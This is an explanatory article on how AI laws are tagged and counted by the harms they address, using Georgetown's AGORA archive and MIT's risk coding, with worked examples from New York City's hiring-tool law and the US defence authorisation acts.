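# Tagging AI laws by the harms they address, and what the counts show

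## How a law is tagged and counted by harm

A team tags an AI law by harm by reading its text and attaching labels from a fixed list. Each label marks a harm the law addresses, such as biased decisions, leaked personal data or physical injury. After tagging several hundred laws from the same list, the team can count the labels and report what share of the laws addresses each harm. The best-known collection of this kind is the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET group that runs AGORA, says the archive contains over 1,000 laws and policies.

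The main reason for tagging laws is that few people will ever read a thousand of them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) starts from the observation that AI governance documents are multiplying faster than knowledge of which risks they cover. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) hoped that tags would help scholars see which harms lawmakers neglect and how priorities shift over time. They also wanted to help people with more practical needs, such as legislators looking for precedents or companies working out which rules apply to them.

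The International Association of Privacy Professionals, the OECD and the National Conference of State Legislatures all compiled lists of AI policies before AGORA existed. Such trackers commonly group their entries by topic, but Arnold and colleagues found that they tended to omit their criteria for including a document and the definitions of their labels. In 2023, CSET's framework for classifying harm from AI incidents and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, supplied a more exact vocabulary. AGORA, which opened in July 2024, adapted its harm tags from CSET and its risk tags from NIST. Researchers at MIT have since recoded the archive against their own list of 24 risks.

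### From a text to a percentage

The team first decides which documents to include. AGORA collects texts that directly and substantively address AI. It excludes general law, which applies to AI but wasn't written for it. For example, it excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but includes a federal guidance document applying the Act to racially discriminatory AI. The team must also decide whether to collect only enacted laws or to add bills, many of which will never pass.

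Researchers call the unit of counting a document, which may be a whole statute or one section of a larger one. A city ordinance of a few pages is one document. AGORA enters the AI-related parts of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly US law on defence policy, as separate documents because the act is mostly about other matters. The act for fiscal year 2026 contains 37 such sections, by the Emerging Technology Observatory's count.

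Coders then need a list of tags and a codebook, which contains written definitions and rules for when each tag applies. AGORA's entry for harm to physical health or safety, for instance, covers death, injury or a reduction in lifespan, and includes a sample of qualifying text and keywords such as "disability" and "illness". Coders cannot record a harm that is not on the list, so the choice of list affects the results. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) objects that existing lists of AI harms tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases and to use inconsistent terms.

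AGORA's coders apply tags based only on operative text, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* describes as text with practical effect, as opposed to tables of contents and explanatory preambles. They also tag only what a document states or clearly and directly implies. For example, a bill could open with findings about human extinction and get no tag for them if its operative clauses only fund a research centre.

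AGORA's tags are yes-or-no, while the MIT project uses a three-point score. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scale. A document scores 1 if it does not mention a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk in a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 if it describes measures with clear procedures, typically over a paragraph or more. The text has to address the risk itself, so a law that sets up an agency counts as covering "governance failure" only if it describes how the agency might fail.

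From these scores Hung and colleagues calculate two fractions:

- Breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ all documents in the collection
- Depth = documents with detailed measures against the risk ÷ documents that mention the risk

Each document counts equally in these fractions, whether it is a city ordinance or a national statute. Hung and colleagues call what they measure documentary attention, partly because their collection includes both enacted and proposed texts. A low score does not show that people are unprotected, since general law may already protect them.

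### What the categories mean

AGORA separates risk factors from harms. A risk factor is a property of an AI system that makes damage more or less likely, such as bias or weak security. A harm is the resulting damage, such as an injury, a financial loss or a violation of rights.

The harm tags are based on the framework in Hoffmann and Frase's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), which draws on CSET's annotation of about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems causing or nearly causing damage. The framework defines an AI harm by four elements: an entity that experiences the harm, which may be a person, a company or a place; a harm event, or a "harm issue" where damage did not occur but reasonably could have; an AI system; and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the damage. The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall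 in Delhi lacked the direct link because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona does qualify as an AI harm, since the car's model had difficulty recognising a jaywalker as a pedestrian.

The framework then divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is harm that an outsider can observe and verify, which covers injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm includes detrimental content, differential treatment, violations of rights, loss of privacy and damage to democratic norms. Both occurred when the Dutch tax authority used a fraud-prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families, many of whom fell into debt, and that treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor. CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about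 deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. People who tag laws rather than incidents will probably show the same pattern.

The framework does not separate catastrophes from minor harms. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread to later work, and in the version they applied to the AI Incident Database, scraped skin counts as physical harm just as death does. AGORA's definition of physical harm sets no scale either. A law against AI-assisted pandemics and a law on minor delivery robot accidents can therefore carry the same harm tag, so the harm counts alone don't show what share of laws address catastrophic risks.

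Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death or comparable damage from misuse of AI or loss of control over it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses how AI systems can provide information useful for developing biological and chemical weapons, and describes loss-of-control scenarios in which they operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

The more familiar concerns are narrower. Privacy concerns are about the collection, use or exposure of personal data. Bias concerns are about outputs that are skewed, especially by race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. Product-safety concerns are about a particular device or system injuring people or damaging property when it fails, as a faulty medical scanner might. The European Union's 2026 amendment of the AI Act, its main law on AI, similarly tied the term "safety component" to adverse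 effects on the health and safety of persons or property.

"Systemic risk" is harder to define because it has two meanings. The older one comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces it through research on the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008, when local failures spread until they threatened the whole financial system. In this general sense, a systemic risk is one that spreads through an entire society or market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for the effects of widespread deployment, such as labour market disruption and people becoming less able to make their own choices.

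In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale to businesses and users further along the value chain. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the Act's examples, which range from major accidents to the spread of false or discriminatory content.

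A coder can count the same harm as systemic under one definition but not the other. If one frontier model gave an attacker usable help with a pathogen, that could be a systemic risk under the Act, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would class it as malicious use. Job losses from thousands of ordinary AI systems are systemic in the general sense but fall outside the Act's definition, because they are not specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues criticise the legal definition for much the same reason, since discrimination and fabricated information from less advanced models can also do widespread damage.

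### One rule, tagged twice

New York City's *Local Law No. 144* (2021) is short enough to serve as a complete example of tagging. It bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates or employees unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit must test for disparate impact, which means checking whether the tool favours some groups over others by sex, race or ethnicity.

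The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, later defined the calculation in its *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023). A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their rate is 40%. The auditor divides that rate by the rate of the group with the highest rate to get an impact ratio. If the highest rate is 50%, the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8.

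By risk factor, the rule is tagged "Bias" because it explicitly addresses bias in the tool. Arnold and colleagues use a rule with nearly the same wording as their model example for this tag. A coder who read the whole law would probably add a transparency tag, because employers must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

To tag the law by harm, the coder has to work out what damage the rule is meant to prevent, which the law never states. The reference to disparate impact suggests discrimination against applicants. The coder would tag that as differential treatment, or as a violation of civil rights if the list has no such entry. A rejected applicant may also lose income, but the law does not mention this. A coder who tags only what the text states or directly implies would leave out "financial loss", though another coder might include it.

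In this case the risk factor and the harm are similar, and some lists do not separate them. Hoffmann and Frase classify bias itself as an intangible harm, and the AI Incident Database's annotation form includes a question on whether anyone received different treatment because of a protected characteristic. In other cases they are very different. For example, if a diagnostic tool works badly for one ethnic group, the risk factor is still bias, but the harm is an untreated disease.

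In *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025) found that, among 147 AI-related documents Congress enacted, about twice as many directly address risk factors as directly address harms. Looking only at the harm tags would therefore make Congress seem about half as concerned with the dangers of AI as looking at the risk-factor tags would.

Local Law 144 also shows a limit of depth as a measure. It would earn the top score on MIT's three-point scale because it requires an audit and notices and sets fines of up to $1,500 per violation. But neither the law nor the rules set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

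### Ten documents, eight percentages

An invented collection makes the effect of the counting rules easier to see. It has six enacted laws and four bills.

| Document | Status | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act with 11 AI sections, one on AI-assisted biological weapons | Enacted | Detailed measures |
| Audits of hiring tools for bias | Enacted | None |
| Audits of credit scoring for bias | Enacted | None |
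| Limits on face recognition in shops | Enacted | None |
| Testing of medical software | Enacted | None |
| National AI strategy, with one sentence on catastrophic misuse | Enacted | Mention |
| Audits of tenant screening for bias | Bill | None |
| Safety tests for the most capable models | Bill | Detailed measures |
| Study commission, with loss of control among its topics | Bill | Mention |
| Labels on deepfakes | Bill | None |

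A researcher who counts whole documents, includes the bills and accepts any mention will report that 4 of the 10 documents, or 40%, address catastrophic risk. Other choices give other figures:

| Collection | Any mention | Detailed measures only |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and bills, defence act whole | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Laws and bills, defence act split | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
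| Enacted laws only, defence act whole | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Enacted laws only, defence act split | 2 of 16 (13%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |

Splitting the defence act into its 11 sections halves the original share, from 40% to 20%. The collection grows from 10 documents to 20, but only one of the sections concerns biological weapons, so the number of relevant documents stays at four. Leaving out the bills has a smaller effect here, lowering the share from 40% to 33%, because the bills include two of the four relevant documents. Ignoring passing mentions means that the strategy and the study commission no longer count as relevant, which lowers the share from 40% to 20%. Together, the three choices lower the share to 6% without any change to the laws.

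The "any mention" column measures breadth. Depth is 50% in every row because it compares only the documents that mention the risk, so reporting depth alone would hide the fall from 40% to 13%.

The ranking of the risks can also change. Three documents in the collection set out detailed measures against bias. Catastrophic risk leads bias by four documents to three if any mention counts, but trails it by two to three if only detailed measures count. Splitting a law can also move a subject up the ranking. Suppose eight of the defence act's 11 sections deal with the security of military AI systems and no other document does. While the act is whole, security accounts for 1 document in 10 and trails both bias and catastrophic risk. After the split, it accounts for 8 in 20, twice the share of catastrophic risk.

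## The AGORA archive and its categories

CSET's analysts used AGORA to count what Congress has enacted on AI, and researchers at MIT used it for their count against 24 risks. Both counts depend on AGORA's rules for what the archive collects, where one document ends and the next begins, and which tags exist. A team from CSET and Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab wrote those rules.

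### Which texts AGORA includes

Laws, regulations and standards must "directly and substantively" address AI to be included in AGORA. Staff members called screeners apply this rule using written instructions.

The word "directly" excludes general law, much of which predates modern machine learning. "Substantively" rules out texts that mention AI only in passing or in language without legal effect, such as the "findings of Congress" at the start of many bills and the explanations that accompany new rules in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

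AGORA generally includes texts on machine learning, machine autonomy or algorithmic decision-making even if they never use the words "artificial intelligence", so it covers rules on self-driving vehicles and synthetic media. A researcher who searched legal databases only for that phrase would miss some of these texts and could get different percentages.

Screeners look for candidate documents mainly in official compilations such as Congress.gov, sometimes with saved searches. They also check informal lists on topics such as frontier models or Chinese AI regulation, and trackers that other organisations keep. One person makes each screening decision and can consult colleagues in difficult cases. Arnold and colleagues hoped to assign two screeners to each document if they had the staff. A wrong exclusion is harder to catch than a wrong tag because no second reader sees the rejected text.

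### From a law to a record

When a large law, such as the defence authorisation act, contains AI provisions among unrelated material, AGORA's staff call it a "package" and split it into sections, subsections or other divisions. A law that is mainly about AI can stay whole, so ten AI provisions could count as one document in a stand-alone AI act but as ten in a defence act.

Screeners also cut most documents into shorter segments for tagging, often along existing section breaks. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system on AGORA and counted 7,893 segments in 947 documents, or about eight per document. The segments averaged 226 words each.

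A document has a tag if at least one of its segments has it, so long documents tend to have more tags than short ones. A statute with 50 segments, one of them about privacy, adds as much to the "privacy" count as a bill entirely about privacy. The public dataset has one table for documents and another for segments, so a researcher can count both ways and see whether the tags rank in the same order.

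Each record also has a status of "proposed", "enacted" or "defunct". "Enacted" means that the issuing authority has approved and finalised the document and that it is, or will be, in effect. "Defunct" presumably covers both bills that failed and rules that an authority later withdrew. Each record shows only the latest status and its date, so the archive is better suited to counting current law than to studying history. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force for more than a year but has since been rescinded, so it should be missing from a count of enacted documents today.

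The dataset also includes unfinished records, which can distort counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory publishes a record once a screener has accepted the document, which may be well before anyone has tagged it. A commercial language model drafts the summaries in the meantime, but human annotators assign the tags. An untagged record can be mistaken for a law that addresses no harm. The dataset has fields showing whether an annotator and a validator have finished with each document, and a careful count would filter on both.

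### The 77 tags

AGORA's list has 77 tags in five groups.

| Group | What its tags record | Example of a tag |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Properties of AI systems that make harm more or less likely | Bias |
| Harms | Damage that the document is meant to prevent | Harm to physical health or safety |
| Governance strategies | What the document does about AI | Evaluation |
| Incentives for compliance | Rewards for complying or penalties for failing to | Access to business opportunities |
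| Application domains | Sectors in which people develop or use AI | Transportation |

Governance strategies make up the largest group. The project's leaders developed this group during the first months of annotation but adapted the risk and harm tags from existing lists. AGORA can therefore describe what a law does in more detail than what it is meant to prevent. A bill that funds a study, convenes experts and orders new guidelines could get three strategy tags and no harm tag.

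In May 2024, AGORA documents had between 0 and 43 tags, with a median of 8 and an average of 10.2. Mathur and colleagues report 1,702 "unique tags", probably because they counted each combination of tags as a separate tag.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, published adapted definitions of most of the risk-factor tags, and the Emerging Technology Observatory explained safety and security in its analysis of Congress. In paraphrase, the tags cover the following:

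| Risk factor | What the document addresses |
|---|---|
| Bias | Undesirable bias in a system's outputs, for example by race or gender |
| Interpretability and explainability | Systems whose workings are opaque, or whose output is hard to make sense of in context |
| Privacy | Unauthorised use or disclosure of personal information in a system's inputs or outputs |
| Reliability | Failure to perform as required under expected conditions over time |
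| Robustness | Failure under unusual conditions, such as hostile inputs or unfamiliar data |
| Safety | Possible damage to human life, health, property or the environment |
| Security, including cybersecurity | Weaknesses in AI systems, their supply chain and the digital systems around them |
| Transparency | Lack of information about a system or about what went into its decisions |

The harm tags include harm to health or safety, harm to infrastructure, violation of rights or liberties, detrimental content and financial loss. Each tag is broad. In laws that Congress enacted, for example, the health or safety tag applies both to provisions on autonomous weapons and to an investigation of how AI affects children's cognitive development.

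AGORA's safety risk factor overlaps with its categories of harm. AGORA treats safety as a property of the system but defines it by possible effects on life, health, property and the environment, most of which are harms. Many documents will have both the safety tag and the tag for harm to health, so adding the two tags' totals would count those documents twice.

Definitions can also change. The project's leaders have revised the list in response to annotators and users, and a Google document has replaced the web version of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA codebook*. Anyone comparing counts from different years should check that the tag had the same definition in both.

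### Catastrophic risk has no tag of its own

None of the tags above separates catastrophe, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control from ordinary safety. The best evidence that AGORA lacks such a tag comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who compared 44 policy and company documents from the United States and China in the spring of 2024. Zachary Arnold, the AGORA paper's lead author, shared the list of tags with them, and they adapted its risk definitions and added their own category, "dangerous capabilities".

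The new category covers AI capabilities that could pose critical, large-scale threats to national security. Siddiqui and colleagues name chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication. AGORA opened shortly after they finished their analysis. The Emerging Technology Observatory's documentation lists 77 tags, the same total as the 2024 paper, so AGORA has probably not added an equivalent tag since.

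In CSET's analysis of Congress, the safety tag covers provisions on keeping military systems running autonomously where GPS is unavailable. It also covers a provision requiring a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks.

Neither the risk-factor counts nor the harm counts can therefore show how many laws address catastrophic risk. Suppose 30 documents in a set of 200 have the safety tag. Anywhere from 0 to 30 of them could address catastrophic risk, and if the count rose to 60 the following year, the whole increase might be about drones. A low safety count would be just as hard to interpret, because annotators might have recorded some relevant laws only under security or under a harm tag.

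To count the documents on a harm that AGORA has no category for, a researcher has to go back to the texts. AGORA's website has a keyword search, but searching for "biological" would also return grants for biotechnology, and searching for "loss of control" could miss bills on the subject that don't use that phrase. The alternative is to code the documents again with a list that includes the missing category, as the MIT team did.

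Two findings by Siddiqui and colleagues give some idea of what a separate category adds, since both would have been difficult to extract from a general safety tag. They found at least moderate overlap between the American and Chinese documents on every risk they tracked except privacy, including on dangerous capabilities. They also found that Chinese evaluations of AI models focus more on politically sensitive content and less on capabilities that matter for national security.

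### How far the annotators agree

An annotator reads the whole document and decides which tags apply. A second person, the validator, then reviews the full document and discusses any disagreements with the annotator. The project's leaders settle any that remain. Staff alternate between the two roles so that one person's habits do not always prevail. They can also search a record of earlier questions and answers.

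Arnold and colleagues tested this procedure before the launch. They gave 21 documents of various types and jurisdictions to two separate pairs, each an annotator and a validator, and compared the two finished sets of tags. The test therefore measures the disagreement left after review, which is what matters for users of the data.

They report the result as Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

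AC1 = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The overall score was 0.83, and scores for individual tags ranged from 0.43 to 1. Arnold and colleagues describe this as variable but generally substantial agreement.

A score of 0.43 means that the two pairs' agreement was a little less than halfway between chance and perfect. If a tag fits about half of the documents, two pairs who guessed would agree half the time, so a score of 0.43 corresponds to agreement on about 71% of documents, or 15 out of 21. The pairs would disagree about whether the tag applies to the other six.

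How much those six disagreements change a count depends on their direction. If they all go the same way, one pair might apply the tag to 7 documents (33%) and the other to 13 (62%). If they split three and three, both pairs would report the same total but disagree about which documents belong in it. A tag with low agreement can therefore give a usable total and still be unreliable for any particular law. Arnold and colleagues do not say which tag scored 0.43, so it could be one of the harm tags.

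The published figures also seem to contain a labelling error. Arnold and colleagues report a second measure, Guilford's G, as 91.4, with a range from 71.4 to 1. G is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, and AC1 can never be lower than G for yes-or-no tags. Most likely, 91.4 and 71.4 are plain percentages of agreement. The lower one is exactly 15 out of 21, and the two percentages correspond to G values of 0.83 and 0.43. If so, the true AC1 scores are probably somewhat higher than the paper states, because AC1 exceeds G for tags that apply to few documents.

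Plain agreement of 91.4% over 77 tags still means between six and seven disagreements per document, when the average document has only about ten tags. Much of the agreement must come from tags that obviously do not apply, such as "Transportation" for a bill on medical records. The test is also small, and it predates the public release of segment-by-segment tags, which may have made annotators more or less consistent.

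### What the archive contains

When AGORA opened in July 2024, its staff had finished annotating 168 documents. Of these, 140 (83%) were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The other 28 included texts from US states and cities, the Chinese central government and the European Commission. Another 278 documents had passed screening and were still being annotated. The paper's abstract gives the size at launch as "over 330 instruments", which probably includes some of these unfinished documents.

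The archive has grown several times over since then. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) reached version 1.30.0 on June 16, 2026. More than half of the 947 documents that Mathur and colleagues used came from Congress. Hung and colleagues worked with over 1,000, of which 684 were US federal documents whose latest activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The federal share has thus fallen since the launch, but only to around two thirds, so a percentage of all AGORA documents still mostly reflects federal ones.

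AGORA is meant to include all enacted and proposed US federal laws and regulations since 2020 that fall within its scope, and all executive orders since 2020, with a delay of no more than a few months. It also includes other agency documents if they attract major public or scholarly interest. In 2024, Arnold and colleagues considered the set of federal laws and regulations enacted from 2020 to 2023 complete. Hung and colleagues write more cautiously that the current archive covers "most" federal laws and regulations since 2020.

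The Emerging Technology Observatory collects all other documents ad hoc, including those from US states and foreign countries, and warns that they are not necessarily comprehensive or representative. Its announcement of the official release, *Know more about AI policy*, mentions a particular focus on China, but that reflects what the staff chose to look for. The Observatory's next priorities are enacted state laws, Chinese central government documents and major corporate commitments.

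A researcher can therefore reasonably state what share of U.S. federal AI documents since 2020 mention bias. The same figure for China would describe only the documents that staff chose to add, and these may be unrepresentative, since in 2024 staff gave priority to high-profile and consequential documents. A comparison between the two countries would have the same problem. So would a trend line for the whole archive, because a jump in Chinese documents might only mean that someone had time to add them.

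Mathur and colleagues tested their question-answering system on 300 questions from expert commentary on AI policy. Some concerned recent measures that AGORA did not yet include, and for these the system often retrieved related but outdated documents and gave confident wrong answers. People can also reach wrong conclusions if they take a missing record to mean that there is no law.

### The objection about general law

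The main objection to AGORA is that leaving out general law makes some well-governed harms look neglected. AI can also fall under securities regulation, civil rights law and tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Lawmakers have less reason to write an AI law about a harm that older law already covers. There may therefore be few AI-specific documents about such a harm, and it may rank far below one that no older law covers.

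Investment fraud is a plausible example. Using AI to deceive investors already violates securities law, so Congress may see no need for a separate statute. AGORA would then contain little on the subject, and a reader who took the ranking as a list of gaps would wrongly conclude that the law doesn't cover it. Hung and colleagues give this caution about their own results and add that general and AI-specific rules can also overlap or conflict.

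Arnold and colleagues accept that the exclusion makes AGORA an incomplete guide to AI governance, and they advise against using it as a substitute for close legal analysis of a particular region or sector. They defend the exclusion on two grounds. First, general law has no clear boundary, since the set of older laws that bear on AI is potentially unlimited and lawyers can disagree about whether any one of them applies. Second, AGORA does include documents that apply general law to AI, such as guidance on the Civil Rights Act.

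The first argument is a good reason for the rule, because nobody could say how many general laws belong in the denominator of a percentage. Two teams that tried to include them would probably compile very different collections. But the argument does not make the resulting ranking fairer to harms that general law already covers.

The second argument applies only where an authority has written something about AI. A court can hold a company liable for a faulty AI product under ordinary tort law even if no agency has issued guidance. Guidance is also easier to withdraw than a statute. If an agency withdrew its guidance on discriminatory hiring software, a count of enacted AGORA documents would show less law on discrimination, even though the Civil Rights Act would still apply.

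AGORA excludes laws that don't address AI directly, which probably affects its coverage of some catastrophic risks more than others. Laws against biological weapons apply to a person who builds one with the help of AI, but the archive omits those that don't address AI, so a count based on it will understate the law on this kind of misuse. Much less older law covers loss of control over an AI system, so a count of AI-specific documents is likely to come closer to the full extent of the law on that risk.

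## What Congress enacted between 2020 and 2025

Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam published their AGORA analysis of Congress in July 2025 as two Emerging Technology Observatory posts. One covers where the legislation came from and which sectors it concerns, and the other covers risk factors, harms and governance strategies. The analysis includes the 147 AI documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, a set that should be nearly complete.

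### Where the 147 documents come from

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, 111 of the 147 documents (76%) are parts of the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The other 36 come from 19 laws, some mainly about AI and others about subjects such as energy conservation or airport operations. Five NDAAs became law in the period, for fiscal years 2021 to 2025, and the 2023 act supplied the most AI documents.

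The defence acts would make up a much smaller share in a count of whole laws, at 5 of 24, or 21%. The first post concludes that Congress, contrary to conventional wisdom, has enacted many AI-related laws and provisions. That is true of provisions, but 24 laws in just over five years is a more modest record.

The defence acts also carry three times the weight of everything else in the count for any tag:

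Share of all documents with a tag = 0.76 × share of defence documents with it + 0.24 × share of other documents with it

A third of the defence documents comes to 37, and only 36 documents come from outside the defence acts. If bias came up in all 36 of those and in no defence document, it would still rank below a subject that came up in a third of the defence documents.

The most common application domain among the 147 documents is the military and public safety, which includes intelligence, weapons and disaster response. For example, a section of the 2024 defence act orders a pilot programme that uses AI to plan aerial refuelling, and a section of the 2023 act orders a draft policy to increase the intelligence agencies' use of AI tools that need no programming. The defence act also tends to accumulate unrelated amendments, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad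 and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025), which describes it as one of the few regular bills that still get through Congress.

### The most common tags

Besides the two-to-one lead of risk factors over harms, the Emerging Technology Observatory reports the leading tags in each group:

| Group | Most common tags |
|---|---|
| Risk factors | Security, then reliability, then safety |
| Harms | Harm to health or safety, violation of rights or liberties, harm to infrastructure |
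| Governance strategies | Government studies, government support, evaluation, governance development, convening |

"Governance development" means ordering someone to write further rules or frameworks, and "convening" means bringing agencies, companies or researchers together. Performance requirements, pilot programmes and new institutions are much less common.

The posts show the distributions in charts, and their text gives rankings rather than counts. Readers can get exact figures from the public dataset, whose documentation lists a true-or-false column for each tag. The Emerging Technology Observatory released version 1.20.0 of the dataset on July 16, 2025, a week before the first post. A recount would have to include only documents that Congress enacted in the period, and it might differ slightly from the charts if annotators changed any records between the analysis and the release.

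Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam attribute security's first place to the number of defence documents. The same explanation probably applies to reliability. An army that buys an autonomous vehicle wants it to work and to resist enemy hacking, whether or not anyone is worried about AI itself. One of their examples of reliability is a research law, outside the defence acts, that allows a federal agency to set up testbeds for finding out how AI systems fail. But in a procurement programme, a reliability tag may record little more than that the buyer wants a product that performs as promised. The total for risk factors therefore probably overstates how much of this legislation is about protecting people from AI.

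### What the "safety" tag hides

The safety tag covers both military navigation without GPS and a review of defences against AI-enabled biological attacks. Each document adds one to the safety count, even though a biological attack could kill huge numbers of people, far more than a drone might if it got lost and crashed into a building.

The biological provision is Section 1069 of the 2025 defence act. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1069 ("Biodefense posture reviews")* (2024) gives its full text and its five tags. "Safety" is the only risk factor tag, and "Harm to health/safety" is the only harm tag. The other three are strategy tags for evaluation, governance development, and government study or report.

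Very little of the section is about AI. It requires the Secretary of Defense to examine the department's biodefence work by the end of 2026 and again by the end of 2029, and it lists nine elements for each review. AI comes up only in the fifth, which covers the methods the department uses "to address biological attacks with emerging artificial intelligence and cyber capabilities". Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam take this to mean attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, but it could also mean using AI to respond to attacks, in which case the provision is about a use of AI and not a danger from it.

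Another provision in the same act, Section 1638, bears on catastrophic risk. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, it states a US policy that the use of AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or human decision-making about nuclear weapons. The section is labeled a "sense of Congress" in its heading, which usually means it expresses an opinion without binding anyone. A strict annotator could therefore treat it as non-operative and not give it a safety tag.

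Other tags combine provisions that a reader would probably want to keep apart. The security tag covers both threats to AI systems and threats from people who use AI. Section 6504 of the 2025 act sets up an AI Security Center in the National Security Agency to write guidance on preventing attacks on AI. Section 1515 orders an evaluation of security products for the Defense Department's mobile devices, including defences against AI-driven phishing. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam use both sections as examples of governing security.

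The examples tagged "violation of rights or liberties" are mostly about online abuse, such as deepfakes and forged content. One is a study of how outsiders exploit the personal information and accounts of service members and their families. A couple of other documents with the tag concern tools for veterans' healthcare and an investigation of Chinese AI companies that support the camps in Xinjiang. None of the examples resembles New York City's rule on hiring tools, so the tag's high rank doesn't show that Congress has legislated against biased algorithms.

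"Evaluation" is easy to misread too. One of its two common forms in these laws is the impact assessment, which elsewhere in AI policy usually means a check for harm to the people affected. The example from the 2021 defence act instead checks whether technology is useful. It orders the Coast Guard to assess unmanned vessels and satellite tracking for "potential use to support missions", and to report every two years on how they affect its effectiveness. The other form, the conformity assessment, tests whether a system meets expectations set beforehand. For example, a section on faster procurement in the 2024 act calls for a process to "rapidly validate" that commercial products meet military needs.

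### Whether Congress cares more about using AI than about its dangers

Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam found that fewer documents mention risks or harms than propose strategies such as funding, meetings or new institutions. They suggest that Congress may be more focused on harnessing AI than on addressing its downsides.

The comparison is weak evidence for this. A law has to do something, so nearly every document should have at least one strategy tag, even those written entirely to prevent harm. Section 1069 has three strategy tags, one risk factor and one harm. If every law Congress passed were like it, every document would address a danger, and strategy tags would still outnumber risk factor tags by three to one. A document can also both promote AI and guard against its dangers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 246 ("Report on autonomy integration in major weapon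 systems")* summarises an order for a list of weapons that could get autonomy software, with timelines and costs, but also plans to test that the software is safe and secure.

The content of the provisions supports the suggestion better. When the 2025 defence act cleared Congress, the Emerging Technology Observatory listed its AI provisions in 23 entries, each with a short summary. On a generous reading, eight of them deal with a danger from AI or a threat to AI systems and their data, including the provisions on biodefence, nuclear weapons and phishing. The other 15 are about using AI or preparing to use it, and cover subjects such as training courses, maintenance, financial audits, target recognition and underwater vehicles. The evaluation examples also support the suggestion, since a tag that sounds cautious includes checks on whether the technology helps the mission.

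The rival explanation is that defence acts are the bills that pass, and that they naturally contain programmes and studies. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened through the yearly defence bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills of the year. Much of a defence act instructs a department, so its AI sections tend to order a pilot, a plan or a report. A bill on biased lending or unsafe chatbots would often have to pass on its own, and most bills fail. On this view, the tags mainly show which kind of bill passes, and Congress could be quite worried about AI even if its enacted laws do not reflect it.

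This explains a good deal, but probably not everything. Defence acts can impose strict rules, including on private companies. Basumallik and colleagues note that the 2019 act effectively barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The 2026 act allows the Treasury to prohibit some private American investments in foreign AI, with penalties for violations. Members who wanted binding safety rules for AI developers could have tried to attach them to defence bills, although a controversial amendment might not have survived negotiations.

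The three laws that Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam quote from outside the defence acts don't look very different either. One funds smart-city transport projects, one supports research on detecting manipulated media, and one allows the testbeds for AI. All three provide support, and none places a requirement on a company that develops AI. Three illustrative examples can't settle the matter, but they give no sign that Congress was much stricter when it legislated on AI outside the defence acts.

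A better test would compare the 111 defence documents with the other 36. If defence bills explain the pattern, the other documents should have risk and harm tags noticeably more often and include requirements more often. If the two groups look alike, the suggestion about Congress's priorities becomes more convincing. The posts report the tags for all 147 documents together, but the public dataset would allow the comparison. The smaller group has only 36 documents from 19 laws, so a single law split into several documents could shift the result.

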